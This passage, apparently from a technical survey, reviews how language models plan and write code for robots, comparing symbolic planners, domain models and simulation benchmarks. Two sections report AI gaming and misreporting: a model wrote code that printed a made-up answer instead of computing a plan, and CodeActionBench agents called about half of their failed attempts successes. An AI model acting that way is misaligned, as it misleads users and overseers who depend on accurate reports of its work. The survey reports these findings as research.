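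The claim in the paper's title rests on tests of models up to GPT-4o, and language models have improved greatly since. The case for external checks doesn't depend on that claim, because even a model that is right 99% of the time can't show which of its plans are wrong. A checker can, within the limits of its domain model. For problems that a symbolic planner can already express and solve, Kambhampati and colleagues concede that using the planner directly can be orders of magnitude more efficient.

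### When the language model writes the planner

In *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (2025), Chen, Hao and colleagues remove the fixed domain model. The language model writes a program, as in code as policies, but this program searches for a plan instead of controlling the robot. Other software then carries out the plan.

One model writes the search program, a second program to check the answer, and advice for its next attempt. A fixed script also scores how much real computation the code contains, because the model tends to write code that prints a ready-made answer instead of computing one. When asked for a program to rearrange some blocks, GPT-4o first wrote one that printed a list of moves it had made up. After some advice, it wrote a proper search, which ran out of time, and then a faster one that used an estimate of how far each arrangement was from the goal.

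This method can handle problems that basic PDDL expresses badly, such as robots with different lifting capacities sharing heavy boxes, or drones that must pass through a hole without coming too close to each other. But it has no overall guarantee, because the search relies on a function written by the language model to list the legal moves. If that function allows a mug to pass through a closed door, the search can return a plan that does so. The same model writes the checking program, which may contain the same mistake. After three rounds, the system accepts the latest answer even if it failed the check.

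A reviewer can still find the rules of the world, but they are in new Python code for every task. A domain file that one expert has tested over many tasks is much easier to trust.

### Rules about order

An ordinary PDDL goal describes only the final state. Some instructions are about what happens on the way, such as "wash the mug before you put it away". *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can express them, because its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of states. Wang, Tong and colleagues give the example

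◇π₃ ∧ (¬π₃ U (π₁ ∨ π₂)),

where π₁ stands for delivering a drink, π₂ for delivering an apple and π₃ for delivering a pen. The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". The robot must eventually deliver the pen, but not until it has delivered the drink or the apple.

In their system, HERACLEs, each of these sub-tasks is a phrase in ordinary language. A symbolic planner uses the formula to decide which sub-task comes next, and a language model chooses the robot's actions for that sub-task. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses the model's uncertainty to build a set of candidate actions that contains a correct one with a probability the user chooses. If the set holds a single action, the robot takes it. If it holds several, the system requests a different sub-task from the symbolic planner. If the planner has no alternative, the system requests help from a person.

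The resulting guarantee covers the success rate across missions, say 95%, but not the outcome of any particular mission. It also assumes that the robot performs every skill without error and has the right location and label for every object, which can't be guaranteed for any household robot. The formulas leave out the operator "always", so the user can't simply write that the robot must always keep knives away from children. Even so, a formula of this kind is short enough for a person to inspect, and it fixes the order of the sub-tasks without anyone having to describe each one in logic.

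### SCLPlan: search first, then ask the language model

The designs described so far give the planner or the language model a fixed role. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) presents SCLPlan, a system that changes these roles while the robot works. It uses the symbolic planner whenever the planner can solve the whole task, and the language model otherwise. An engineer writes a domain model, which may be incomplete, and describes each action in plain language. The system then runs the following loop, condensed into pseudocode.

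```text
repeat until the task is complete:
    goal  = language model writes a PDDL goal from the instruction
    state = perception lists the current facts
    plan  = planner searches for a way from state to goal

    if there is a plan:
        carry out its actions in order
        if every action succeeds: the task is complete, stop

    # no plan exists, or an action failed
    state  = perception updates the facts
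    action = language model proposes one next action
    needed = the preconditions of that action
    repair = planner searches for a way from state to needed
    if repair contains any steps: carry them out
    carry out the proposed action
```

The language model proposes an action based on the current state, the descriptions of the actions and the history of the task, including any failures. The planner then searches for steps that would satisfy the action's preconditions. If no steps are needed, the robot may act. Otherwise, the steps it finds are the repair, and they go through the same routine as the main plan. If no repair exists or one of its steps fails, the language model receives a description of the failure and can try something else. The language model can also declare the task finished.

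For the mug, the language model only has to write the goal `(in mug cupboard)`. The planner finds the three steps and the robot carries them out. Suppose instead that the planner has found no plan, the robot is already holding the mug, and the language model proposes placing it in the closed cupboard. The planner now needs a state with both `(holding mug)` and `(open cupboard)`, so it returns three steps: put the mug on the counter, open the cupboard, and pick the mug up again. This works, but the robot picks up the mug twice because the check covers one action at a time and catches the closed cupboard only after the robot is holding the mug. During a repair, the planner also considers only the missing preconditions. If the domain model listed the stove as a surface, putting the mug on a hot stove would be an equally valid repair.

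The language model fills in when the domain model lacks an action that the task needs. Byrd and colleagues asked simulated robots to cook an egg and to rinse a pan, but the domain model included no action for either. The language model had to infer that running water cleans a pan, while the planner ensured that the robot was holding the pan before trying to put it anywhere. The planner found a complete plan for nearly every task in a simple household benchmark but for almost none in this harder set, so the share of the work that is fully guaranteed varies greatly with the task.

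When the language model proposes an action, the only guarantee is that the action's preconditions hold, according to the domain model, when the robot acts. The action may still be useless, and a series of such actions may never reach the goal. If the engineer left out a precondition, the check will not catch actions that violate it.

Adding the planner probably helps in most cases, but it also adds a new way to fail, so Byrd and colleagues' claim that "one loses nothing" by adding it is too strong. The loop stops once a plan has run without an error, so a wrong goal can end the task early. With `(open cupboard)` as its goal, SCLPlan would open the door and report success, whereas a language model working step by step might have noticed that the mug was still on the counter.

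### What the domain model costs

Someone has to write all those facts and actions. Kamale and Berenson note that engineers must also revise a hand-written model whenever the task, the objects, the surroundings or the robot's abilities change. Four actions are enough for a mug and a cupboard, but a kitchen with a dishwasher, a tray and a person who keeps moving things needs far more, and each new action may interact with the existing ones. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni planned for jointed objects, where turning one link also turns every link after it. The domain model has to spell out such side effects, or the planner will plan for an object that behaves differently from the real one.

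A planner can use only the object types and facts defined in its domain model. On a physical robot, Byrd and colleagues used a detector that can search for almost any phrase, but it searched only for the object types on a list they had made. They also set each type's permanent properties by hand, such as whether the robot could pick it up. Likewise, a planner for the mug would ignore a kettle blocking the way if the domain model had no fact for "blocked".

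Some goals can't be expressed as facts. "Make the kitchen look nice" is an obvious example, but practical requests can cause trouble too. One task in Kamale and Berenson's tests was to unscrew an engine's oil cap, add oil and screw the cap back on. The cap is fastened at both the start and the end, so if the goal is only that the cap is fastened, the planner would return an empty plan. Someone has to add a fact recording that the cap has been open at some point. Later versions of PDDL added numbers, durations and preferences, which could express "a bit to the right" as a distance, but many robot systems still use the basic version. Other tasks depend on things that nobody could have put in a goal. Byrd and colleagues told a robot that a nearby person knew something about a missing bag. The person agreed to hand it over only in return for a drink.

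Even when a fact fits the symbolic model, the robot may not be able to perceive it. A camera can usually show whether a door is open, but not whether a screw is tight or what is behind a closed door. Classical planning assumes that the starting state is fully known, and under the closed-world assumption any fact missing from that state is treated as false. If the milk is in the closed fridge and no camera has seen it, the state doesn't list it, and the planner reports that it can't deliver the milk. The plan won't include looking in the fridge unless someone has modelled looking as an action and uncertainty as a fact. A language model can guess that the milk may be in the fridge without any such modelling.

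The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of facts the planner tracks. With n facts that can each be true or false, there are up to 2ⁿ states, or about a million for 20 facts and about a trillion for 40. Good planners avoid most of them by estimating which states are closer to the goal, but even these planners eventually become too slow as the number of facts grows. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni stress that this is a serious problem for robots working alongside people, who keep changing the scene and forcing the planner to start again. A symbolic planner also returns nothing until it has a complete plan, so the robot stands idle while the person waits.

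Their solution was to replace the planner with Teriyaki, a version of GPT-3 trained on 9,000 problems that a symbolic planner had solved. Teriyaki writes plans in the same notation, one action at a time, so the robot can start on the first action while the model writes the rest. This cut the waiting time by about 61%. But Teriyaki failed to solve 4.5% of the test problems, and an early start makes those failures harder to deal with. A checker can test each action's preconditions as the action appears, but it can't confirm that the plan reaches the goal until the last action is written, and by then the robot may have finished half the job.

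### Domain models that a language model writes

Several recent methods try to reduce the effort of building the domain model, the part that takes the most work. PDDL-ART starts from a single demonstration, recorded as camera images and the positions of the gripper and the objects, along with a short description of the task and a list of action names. A vision-language model has to supply what each action requires and does, together with all the facts, the starting state and the goal.

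Most of the method consists of checks on what the model wrote. A parser looks for errors in the notation. A planner tries to solve the problem and reports a failure if it finds no plan or an empty one. The vision-language model compares the starting state with the first image, and the plan with the task description. A simulated robot then tries to carry out the plan. If it succeeds, software matches each of its movements to the most similar part of the demonstration, and the vision-language model checks whether the action's preconditions and effects hold in both. The vision-language model can also call a tool that measures distances and another that retrieves the last known value of a fact, which helps with things no image shows. Every failure goes back to the model, which makes a small correction.

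With OpenAI's o3 and only the checks that come before execution, the planner found a plan for changing an oil filter in all ten trials, but none matched the demonstrated task. All ten plans were valid solutions to the problem the planner received, which described the task incorrectly. Adding the later checks raised the number of matching plans to six.

The planner's proof therefore remains valid when the domain model is generated, but its premise is less certain. When an expert writes the model, the proof depends on the expert having understood the robot and the kitchen. In PDDL-ART, it depends on a vision-language model having interpreted one demonstration correctly and a model of the same kind having caught its mistakes. Kamale and Berenson acknowledge that the judging model can hallucinate and introduce errors into parts of the file that were correct. Their method also covers only fully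 visible situations in which every action has a predictable result.

Kambhampati and colleagues prefer to have a language model draft the domain model and an expert correct and approve it. This seems better where safety matters, because one careful review covers every plan the planner later makes with that model. PDDL-ART's files contain only what the demonstrated task needs, so a reviewer would have to start again with each new task, but could at least read the files. Kamale and Berenson point out that when other methods learn domain models from robot data, people often can't tell whether a failure came from a badly defined fact, perception or the order of the actions.

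A demonstration can't reveal a precondition that always held during it. If the mug in the demonstration is empty, the recording doesn't distinguish "pick up a mug" from "pick up an empty mug". The language model may add a fact for "full" anyway, because its training text covers coffee, and such background knowledge is probably the best reason to let it write the first draft. If the model omits that fact, the planner will prove the plan correct even when the mug is full and the robot will spill the coffee.

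## Simulation tests of models that write robot code

To learn how often a robot will succeed with generated code, researchers have to run the code many times, because neither a careful reading nor a planner's proof shows this. They mostly do so in simulation, where a physics program computes how the robot and the objects around it move. Dropping a simulated mug does no damage, and the experimenter can put it back in exactly the same place for the next attempt. The simulator also stores the true position of every object. Experimenters can give these positions to the robot's program or withhold them, which helps distinguish errors in the code from errors in perception.

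### The first comparison, from 2022

Liang and colleagues tested code as policies on a simulated arm with ten coloured blocks and ten coloured bowls. Eight tasks took several steps, such as putting the blocks in matching bowls. Six more depended on geometry, such as placing the blocks in a diagonal line. They ran 50 trials per task and compared the generated programs with CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in plain language instead of code.

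The tests also divided instructions into familiar ones, which could appear in the prompt's examples or in CLIPort's training data, and new ones, which could not. They divided the details of each task, such as which block or which corner, in the same way.

| Request | Kind of task | CLIPort | Plain-language planner | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instruction, familiar details | Several steps | 79% | 86% | 97% |
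| Familiar instruction, familiar details | Geometry | 97% | not applicable | 89% |
| Familiar instruction, new details | Several steps | 37% | 88% | 98% |
| Familiar instruction, new details | Geometry | 0% | not applicable | 73% |
| New instruction, new details | Several steps | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| New instruction, new details | Geometry | 0% | not applicable | 62% |

CLIPort did best on geometry tasks when it had trained on the request, but it scored zero on them when the details changed. The plain-language planner has no geometry results because it can't calculate an exact position. Generated code did best on new requests, although its geometry score also fell, from 89% to 62%.

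In a separate test without a robot, Liang and colleagues had models write 37 short functions for robotics problems and checked the results with human-written tests. The strongest model passed 81% when it wrote each answer in one piece, and 95% when it could break the answer into smaller named functions. Code in the second style is also easier to read, so greater legibility did not reduce the pass rate in this test.

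Fu and colleagues object that results like those in the table don't show how much of the work the model did. The early systems relied on high-level primitives that people had tuned, and much of the skill may have been in those. (Their example of such a primitive, `stack_objs_in_order`, is an unlucky one, since the 2022 model wrote that function itself. It did so, however, by calling a ready-made function that puts one object on another.)

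### How much the primitives contribute

Fu and colleagues built CaP-X, a framework that includes a benchmark that removes this help in steps. They tested 12 language models, the newest from late 2025, on seven tasks: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials in each of eight tiers.

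| Tier | Information about the scene | Primitives | What the model sees before it writes more code |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Exact positions from the simulator | High-level | It writes one program only |
| S2 | Estimates from camera images | High-level | It writes one program only |
| S3 | Estimates from camera images | Low-level, with examples of their use | It writes one program only |
| S4 | Estimates from camera images | Low-level, without examples | It writes one program only |
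| M1 | Estimates from camera images | High-level | Printed output and error messages |
| M2 | Estimates from camera images | High-level | The same text, plus a camera image |
| M3 | Estimates from camera images | High-level | The same text, plus a written description of what has changed |
| M4 | Estimates from camera images | Low-level, with examples of their use | The same as in M3 |

When a model wrote only one program, average success rose at each step from S4 to S1. Programs built from low-level primitives crashed more often, but crashes explain only part of the difference, because many programs ran to the end and still left the cube on the table.

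For comparison, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote scripts for the same tasks with the same primitives. They knew the system and could run and debug their scripts until they were satisfied, while each model had to submit its first draft. Even so, the authors' scripts succeeded in only 88.5% of trials on average. Given this advantage, Fu and colleagues call the human figure close to an upper bound. No model matched it in the hardest tier.

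Some of those failures had little to do with the code. In simulated trials, human-written code succeeded 73% of the time on the stacking task and 100% of the time on wiping up a spill. Even correct code can fail because of a grounding error. The S1 tier is designed to remove such errors, so that any remaining failures are more likely to come from the program.

A single program written in advance is easiest to review and most likely to work when it uses high-level primitives, but these primitives allow a narrower range of behaviour.

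Training can make a small model much better at using high-level primitives. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model whose code left out picking up the cube, by trial and error with exact positions, then tested it with noisy camera estimates. Its success rate rose from 25% to 80% for lifting a cube (human-written code reached 93%), from 4% to 44% for stacking (73%) and from 30% to 93% for wiping (100%). The original model's weakness was therefore mostly in how it wrote code, and training with rewards from a simulator corrected much of it.

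### Trying again

Printed output and error messages helped most models correct their programs, but adding a camera image at each turn made results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seldom trained on code together with images of physical tasks. When a separate vision-language model described the scene in text and then reported what had changed after each program ran, models succeeded more often than with text alone or with camera images.

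Agents without any description worked around this by adding lines of code that printed the estimated positions of objects, or compared the heights of two cubes to confirm that one was on top of the other. These lines also leave a record of the program's estimates and comparisons, which a human reader can later check against the video.

Low-level primitives were less of a handicap when the model had repeated attempts and written descriptions. With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better on low-level primitives than it had with a single program built from high-level ones, and it matched its results on high-level primitives with the same feedback. The model can therefore compensate for missing scaffolding by working longer, though that makes the code harder to review.

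Fu and colleagues used these findings to build CaP-Agent0, which uses low-level primitives, the written descriptions and a library of nine functions collected from earlier successes. At each turn, it collects nine draft programs from either one model or three, and another model merges them. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written scripts on four of the seven tasks. Those scripts ran once and didn't observe the scene again, so some of CaP-Agent0's advantage comes from being allowed to react.

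In two longer tasks, a simulated wheeled humanoid had to find a radio or a soda can, drive to it and pick it up. CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 56% of trials with the radio, against 36% for the human code and 24% for a single generated program built from low-level primitives. With the can, the figures were 72%, 72% and 32%. The robot often lost sight of the radio when it drove too close, and CaP-Agent0 then moved the robot to a better viewpoint. When the robot knocked the can over, CaP-Agent0 calculated a new grasp. Each task had only 25 trials, so CaP-Agent0's lead over the human code on the radio was just five trials.

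### Against vision-language-action models

Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with three vision-language-action models on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks to catch models that have merely memorised the originals. One type of change swaps the positions of objects, such as a frying pan and a coffee pot. Another changes the instruction, so that "put the moka pot on the stove" becomes a request to put the frying pan there.

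Two of the trained models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time. The table compares the third, π0.5, with CaP-Agent0.

| Task set | Positions changed: π0.5 | Positions changed: CaP-Agent0 | Instruction changed: π0.5 | Instruction changed: CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 17% | 22% | 1% | 18% |
| Goals | 38% | 26% | 0% | 17% |
| Spatial relations | 20% | 12% | 1% | 14% |

Generated code led under all three changes of instruction, while π0.5 led under two of the three changes of position. Both succeed far too rarely for use in a kitchen, and with success rates this low, the direction of the gaps matters more than their size.

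The direction of the difference makes sense because the object's name in a program is an argument to a function, so a different noun in the request sends the arm to a different object. A network trained on one instruction in a familiar scene may repeat the motion that worked there. CLIPort's sharp drop in performance on new instructions in 2022 looks like the same problem. In both comparisons, the readable method was more flexible on new instructions. People who say that readable plans reduce flexibility usually mean flexibility of movement.

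The test favours the coding agent in one way. Fu and colleagues point out that the trained models had learned from a different set of instructions, and that further training on varied wording might help those models. CaP-Agent0, though, had no training on these tasks.

### Without specialist perception

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate network that finds objects in CaP-X, along with depth cameras, grasp planners and ready-made skills. Its agents receive ordinary colour images from three cameras on a two-armed robot. To locate a mug, an agent can choose a point on it in one image, move the wrist camera, find the same point in a second image and call a function that triangulates the distance. It can also estimate distance from the apparent size of the gripper, or reach out until a finger touches something. The supplied functions do the geometry and move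 the arms, while the agent decides where to move them and why.

Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness on 25 tasks, including pressing a stapler, stacking bowls and hanging a mug on a rack. Each combination had three attempts at each task, for a total of 675 attempts. A hidden program scored the attempts, and the agent never saw the results. Overall, 27% of attempts succeeded, but the combinations' success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. The table shows five of the combinations.

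| Model and harness | Successes in 75 attempts | Tasks solved in all three attempts | Median time per attempt | Median cost per attempt | Failed attempts that the agent reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 55 | 15 of 25 | 8 minutes | $3.09 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5, shared harness | 37 | 7 of 25 | 20 minutes | $3.71 | 13 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 9 of 25 | 23 minutes | $4.88 | 11 of 41 |
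| Gemini 3.6 Flash, shared harness | 15 | 3 of 25 | 13 minutes | $0.61 | 19 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shared harness | 2 | 0 of 25 | 18 minutes | $1.79 | 1 of 73 |

GPT-6 Astra performed impressively given how little help it had. Its result suggests that raw images now hinder models less than they did in CaP-X, though Lyu and colleagues did not compare them with written descriptions.

The three attempts at each task started from the same scene, so they also test repeatability. Claude Opus 5 in the shared harness solved 12 tasks on some attempts but not others, and GPT-6 Astra did so on seven. The agent writes new code for each attempt, so a person who watched one successful run would learn less about the next than they might expect.

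The robot is stationary for almost all of each attempt. In GPT-6 Astra's median attempt, it moved for about 33 seconds out of eight minutes, and the rest was thinking, waiting for the provider and processing. Kimi K3, the slowest model, took a median of 45 minutes. The total bill divided by the number of successes was about $4.60 for GPT-6 Astra, $3.50 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and $8 for Claude Opus 5 in the shared harness. Gemini is the cheapest by this measure, but it failed four times for every success, so the saving only helps users who can tolerate those failures and detect them.

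The agents often reported success when they had failed. They could state at the end of an attempt whether the task was complete, but many ran out of calls or time first, which is why Claude Sonnet 5 has so few false reports. Across all nine combinations, agents gave a verdict on 146 failed attempts and called 74 of them successes. GPT-6 Astra did much better, correctly reporting failure 14 times and falsely claiming success three times. Even so, a household that relied on the robot to report its own mistakes would miss some of them.

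The four most successful combinations sent most of their commands as programs, while the other five mostly called functions one at a time. Software errors were rare. Of the 2,167 programs that GPT-6 Astra ran, only ten stopped with an error or broke the rules of the sandbox, but more than a quarter of its attempts failed. Among all 491 failures, Lyu and colleagues found 280 with no sign that the gripper had ever reached the right place. In another 77 it never clearly had control of the object, and in 122 it got that far but didn't finish the step or undid it afterwards. Checking that code runs without errors is easy to automate, but it would have caught very few of these failures.

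### What changes when the simulator helps

The *Embodied First Exam* measures how much agents gain from privileged access to the simulation. Wang and colleagues gave eight agents a core set of 456 hard tasks from a collection of 1,156. In the standard setting, the agent has only the robot's sensors and usually can't start again. In the privileged setting, it can read the full state of the simulation and reset it any number of times, then submit its best solution.

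In the standard setting, GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 34% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25%, Gemini 4 Argon 24%, and none of the other five agents more than about 10%. The scores are low partly because the researchers left out tasks that they judged easy or that a screening model had solved. They also don't measure generated code alone, because agents could choose their method and in this setting mostly steered the robots directly.

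Of the 391 tasks tested in both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 303 with the simulator's help and 116 without it. To find out which kind of help mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the model again, adding one feature at a time to the standard setting. The success rate rose from 28% to 45% when the agent could look up the exact state of every object, to 53% when it could reset instead, and to 68% when it could do both.

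Perfect perception helped the agent less than being able to try again. With resets, two-thirds of the successes came after the agent had returned to a saved state partway through the task, which let it repeat the difficult step without redoing the earlier ones. This is a problem for physical robots because, although their cameras may improve, they can't undo mistakes such as dropping an egg.

Failure rates rose most between the privileged and standard settings when the work had to be precise. The rate rose from 34% to 80% for assembling parts, but only from 23% to 35% for placing objects. In one task, the robot had to fit the front guard onto a fan, which works only if the guard is within 5 degrees of straight. Claude Opus 5.5 held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off straight and pushed, which moved the whole fan.

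Programs matter most when the robot's surroundings keep changing while the model thinks. On 54 tasks, Wang and colleagues also kept the simulation running during the agent's thinking time. GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17, Claude Opus 5.5's from 10 to 4 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 15 to 5. Nearly all agents wrote programs in these runs, and in 82% of the sampled attempts the program ran the control loop, reading the sensors and adjusting the movement without waiting for the model. A reviewer can read such a loop if somebody pauses the agent before it starts the program, but the pause would take time that the task may not allow.

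### Walking and grasping

Tests with humanoid robots show most clearly how much depends on the layer below the generated code. In a simulated soccer match from the *Embodied First Exam*, agents had to control two humanoids joint by joint. When they had no graphics processor for training, they wrote walking gaits by hand, and none of their 20 attempts in the standard and real-time settings won. In another version, they had a processor and a training library, and most attempts trained a neural network to control the robots. Four of 20 attempts won, all using a trained network, which people cannot read, in place of readable gait code. Wang and colleagues caution that the two versions differed in several ways.

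Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. In its tests, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

Walking is close to solved in simulation when the robot has a balance controller. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), nine models wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages along the way.

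GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks, which were navigation, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. On the other six tasks, which included loading a dishwasher and watering plants, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

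The models had the most trouble using the robot's hands. The nine models' 90 attempts ended with only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it. Low-level access makes this kind of solution possible, but pressing with the palms wouldn't work for most mugs.

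In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once even though their instructions said it was fragile, Laurente-Ticong notes. A careful programmer could respond to that warning with a lower speed or a gentler approach, and a reader could check the code for either, but neither helps much if the robot can't hold the dish securely.

### What the scores leave out

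Simulation results are easiest to trust for the scenes the researchers simulated. Lyu and colleagues used one fixed scene per task, with no variation in clutter, lighting or table height, so their three attempts measure how consistent an agent is, not how well it would perform in another kitchen. Wang and colleagues also fixed the starting scene of each task and gave each agent a single attempt. Artificial Analysis varied its scenes but tested only ten tasks.

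A benchmark's choice of tasks can decide which model ranks first. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, which has 42 simulated tasks, because it excelled at those that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Specialised robot models were better at precise work, so a few more precision tasks might have put one of them first.

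Contact is harder to simulate than position. The simulator has to approximate friction, the give of a rubber fingertip and the way cloth folds, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in reality. Depth cameras can also behave differently in reality, as probably happened with the ACE-CaP team's charger program. The scores also barely reflect rough handling, because most of Lyu and colleagues' tasks count as solved if the objects end up in the right place, even if the robot bumps the table on the way. Their motion planner checks only whether the robot will hit itself, so the model has to detect other obstacles, such as a closed door, from the images.

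People are usually missing from these scenes too, and they are hard to add realistically. Understanding Robots describes how Fetch Robotics' warehouse simulation assumed that workers would always walk to the nearest robot. They didn't, and this small error greatly affected the software's performance.

None of the five benchmarks measures whether a person could have reviewed the code. The papers describe programs as interpretable or report saving them for later analysis, but a program's clarity doesn't affect the score. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra ran about 29 programs per attempt, and its median attempt took eight minutes. A person approving each program before it ran, without slowing the robot down, would have had well under half a minute for each.

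## Planning tests with and without a symbolic planner

Most failures in the simulated coding tests happened at the gripper, so those tests are little help in judging whether a model chose the right actions in the right order. Planning tests leave out the gripper by either giving the model the problem as a finished PDDL file and checking its answer with a program, or using a simulator that assumes every skill works. If language models can now find correct plans unaided, engineers might be able to drop the symbolic planner, and perhaps the domain model too.

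### Language models as planners

*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models from 2024 on 160 planning problems. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a valid plan for 17% of the problems, while an ordinary planner solved 86%. Results like these supported the claim, made in the title of a paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, that language models can't plan.

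That claim is now out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, updated 2026) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The tasks with blocks had up to 477 of them, compared with at most five in an older test. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt, without tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task and 8 GiB of memory.

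Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three planners, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 only 20 and GPT-3.5 none. Some of the valid plans had hundreds of steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the files with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, but it removes hints, such as the word "open", that a language model could use. The number of tasks solved fell only to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but to 152 for GPT-5. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so training may still have helped it there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before.

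| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best planner in that domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes in a maze (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 |
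| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |

The planners kept a large lead on the elevator and rover tasks and a smaller one on Sokoban. Because planners and language models have such different strengths, using both would work better than using either alone. The table implies that running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro would have raised that to at least 282.

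The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, whereas language models need clusters of graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues also counted any valid plan as a success. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after these tests and would probably solve more of the tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

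### Finding a plan and certifying it

Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with the validator VAL and counted only those that passed. Without that check, a robot could not have told Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 valid plans from its 115 failures.

Checking that a plan is valid is much easier than finding one. VAL goes through the steps once, while a symbolic planner may have to examine millions of states. A robot could therefore get its plans from a language model and have a small, fast program check them. That program would still need a domain model, and the language models in this study also received complete, human-written domain models. The results are a good argument that engineers can sometimes do without the symbolic planner, but they provide little evidence about whether engineers can do without the domain model.

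### Checking one action at a time

SCLPlan, which combines a planner with a language model, shows how much even an incomplete domain model can add. Byrd and colleagues tested three versions of the system. In the first, the language model chose every action itself. The second checked each action's preconditions and used the planner to satisfy any that were unmet. The third also let the planner try to solve the whole task.

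They ran all three on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and on 16 harder tasks of their own in the simulator AI2Thor. An expert wrote the domain models, and the simulators supplied the true state of the scene, so the tests did not involve perception.

| Test and model | Language model alone | With precondition checks | With checks and the full planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-4o | 62% | 97% | 98.5% |
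| ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 81% | 99% |
| AI2Thor, GPT-4o | 5 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| AI2Thor, GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

For GPT-4o in ALFWorld, the precondition checks account for nearly all of the improvement. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained much more from the full planner, which took over most of the planning. In ALFWorld, the planner found a complete plan for at least 94% of the tasks, helped by ready-made actions for heating, cooling and cleaning.

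AI2Thor had no such actions, and there the planner found a complete plan only 0.4% to 1.6% of the time. (These figures must count planning attempts rather than tasks, since one task out of 16 would be 6%.) The precondition checks still helped, even though the domain model almost never covered a whole task. With the full system, 26% of the actions GPT-4o proposed were invalid, and the planner repaired 96% of those. For GPT-4o-mini, 37% were invalid, and the planner repaired 72% of those.

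With the full planner added, GPT-4o-mini completed one fewer AI2Thor task. A difference of one task could easily be chance, but it fits the worry that a wrong formal goal can make the system stop too early. Both models date from 2024. Current ones would probably propose fewer invalid actions, so the checks would have less to repair.

The effect on repeatability was mixed. Byrd and colleagues ran ten ALFWorld tasks ten times each and measured how much the results varied between runs of the same task. GPT-4o alone succeeded in 60% of runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. With the full system, it succeeded every time. For Llama 8B, a much smaller model, success rose from 7% to 77%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 9 points to 39. Llama 8B's results varied little without the full system because it failed nearly every run, and they became less predictable as it succeeded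 more often.

A robot that always succeeds may still act differently from run to run. With the full system, GPT-4o needed about 11 steps per task, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Byrd and colleagues report that repeatability improved on every measure for the stronger models, but in their own figures, the number of steps varied slightly more for Llama 70B with the full system than for Llama 70B alone.

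### From a request to a formal problem

In systems where the language model only translates, success depends on whether the file it writes parses (its notation is correct), is solvable (a planner finds a plan), and matches what the person asked for. Parsing errors are the least dangerous because software catches them at once. Vyas and colleagues found that Llama models often wrote ":preconditions" where PDDL requires ":precondition", which made the action unreadable.

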